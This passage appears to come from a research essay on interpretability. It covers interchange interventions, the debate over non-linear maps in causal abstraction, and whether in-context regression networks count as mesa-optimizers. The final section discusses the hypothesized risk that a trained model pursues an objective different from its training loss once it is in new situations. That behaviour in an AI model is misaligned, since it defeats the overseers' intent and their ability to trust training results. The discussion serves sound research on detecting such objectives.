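An intervention requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction is a theory of such maps, and its usual experiment is the interchange intervention. Suppose one prompt follows y = 2x, another follows y = 3x, and both have the query 3. If the algorithm runs on the first prompt but uses the slope w from the second, its answer changes from 6 to 9. To test the network, the researcher transforms its activations on both prompts so that some coordinates represent w, replaces those coordinates in the first prompt's activations with the second's, reverses the transformation and runs the remaining layers. The intervention succeeds if the network also answers 9. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

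*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test is uninformative if the map can be any invertible function, because every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has activations leading to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

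With a flexible enough map, a network can pass the swap test without running the algorithm. If an activation preserves the whole prompt, the map can recover the prompt, calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. Gradient descent would then fit even a network that uses the ratio rule, just as a suitable energy can be found for any layer.

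Experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. The hypothesized algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. When the map was an eight-layer reversible network, interchange accuracy was essentially perfect even on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps fitted well only late in training, at roughly the time the model learned the task.

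Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a claim of implementation is relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that allowing any map gives a minimal definition, since it provides control over the network, but they don't think every such implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict behaviour that nobody has observed. If a child compares shapes and faces by the same general procedure, for example, the child should also be able to compare arrows. Maps that read information in the form the network uses are more likely to support such predictions. The paper cites work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models handle new variants of a task.

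Sutter's own results support the appeal to generalization, since accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the sentences that trained the map. But Geiger and colleagues go too far in saying that the required maps could not be learned with reversible networks. In an experiment on comparing pairs of inputs, learning failed for one of the three algorithms, while maps for the other two reached nearly perfect accuracy.

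Restricting the map to be linear is sensible, but a linear map may still learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes reached a higher interchange accuracy than the network's own accuracy on the task. A linear map would also miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, as some small recurrent networks do. For regression, a fair test would fit the map on ordinary prompts, freeze it, and apply it to prompts with other input scales, directions and lengths. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network would show how much the map contributes to the accuracy.

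Even with a restricted map, researchers must choose which variables to swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that interchange accuracy compares only the answers after a swap, not the algorithm's inner steps. For example, swapping the final w between the two prompts above gives 9 under gradient descent, Newton's method and the closed formula. To support a claim about Newton's method, researchers would have to swap the successive estimates M₁, M₂ and so on, each in its own layer, and find that an algorithm with different intermediate values does worse.

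### Mesa-optimizers

Part of the interest in these results comes from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally among possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is also an optimizer, and its objective may differ from the training loss. They worried that such a model could perform well in training and then pursue a different objective in new situations.

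The regression networks seemed to be real examples of mesa-optimizers, because their layers lower the error on each prompt's examples and nobody built that process into the architecture. In a forum post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, the commenter davidad called the work "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

Another commenter there, nostalgebraist, considered the label vacuous because any program optimizes some function, since we can always define one that is highest when the program does what it does. nostalgebraist argued that the label should apply only to a system that can adapt to a change of objective. On this view, the networks perform the gradient step for squared error but do not run gradient descent in general.

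For the examples (1, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 8), the slope with the smallest squared error is 4, and the slope with the smallest absolute error is 2. A general optimizer could find either slope if given the matching loss, but the trained layer can only move towards 4 because its weights fix the formula for the squared-error gradient.

However, the requirement is stricter than Hubinger's definition. A least-squares routine in a software library also has one fixed objective, and few people would deny that it optimizes. It is less clear whether the regression networks represent their objective explicitly. The tokens hold the residuals, but no layer needs to sum their squares, and the network never compares the scores of two candidate slopes.

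The more important objection is that the layers search over linear models, not actions or plans. They adjust a linear model of the examples until it predicts a number well, and lowering an error in the activations is not the same as pursuing a goal outside the network. A regression network could meet a loose definition of mesa-optimizer without being evidence that trained models plan.

The regression work contains a mild version of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues described. On regression prompts, von Oswald's sequence networks kept fitting each token to the one before it, although this learned objective no longer suited the task. The result was poorer predictions, not behaviour directed at another goal.

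The claim that layers run an optimization algorithm is even harder to support for language models. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* points out that when a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with Germany, the model has already learned the answer in training, and the examples mainly show which question the user is asking. It isn't obvious what loss the layers would be reducing. Anyone who claims that they reduce one has to specify the loss, the quantity the layers adjust, and how the prompt determines both.

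The forum post groups the regression result with networks that learn to do reinforcement learning within their activations, using rewards they receive while running to choose better actions. Those networks are closer to Hubinger's concern because they select actions, not just predictions. The most direct evidence would come from a researcher locating a model's internal objective, changing it, and finding that the model switched to actions that served the new objective.
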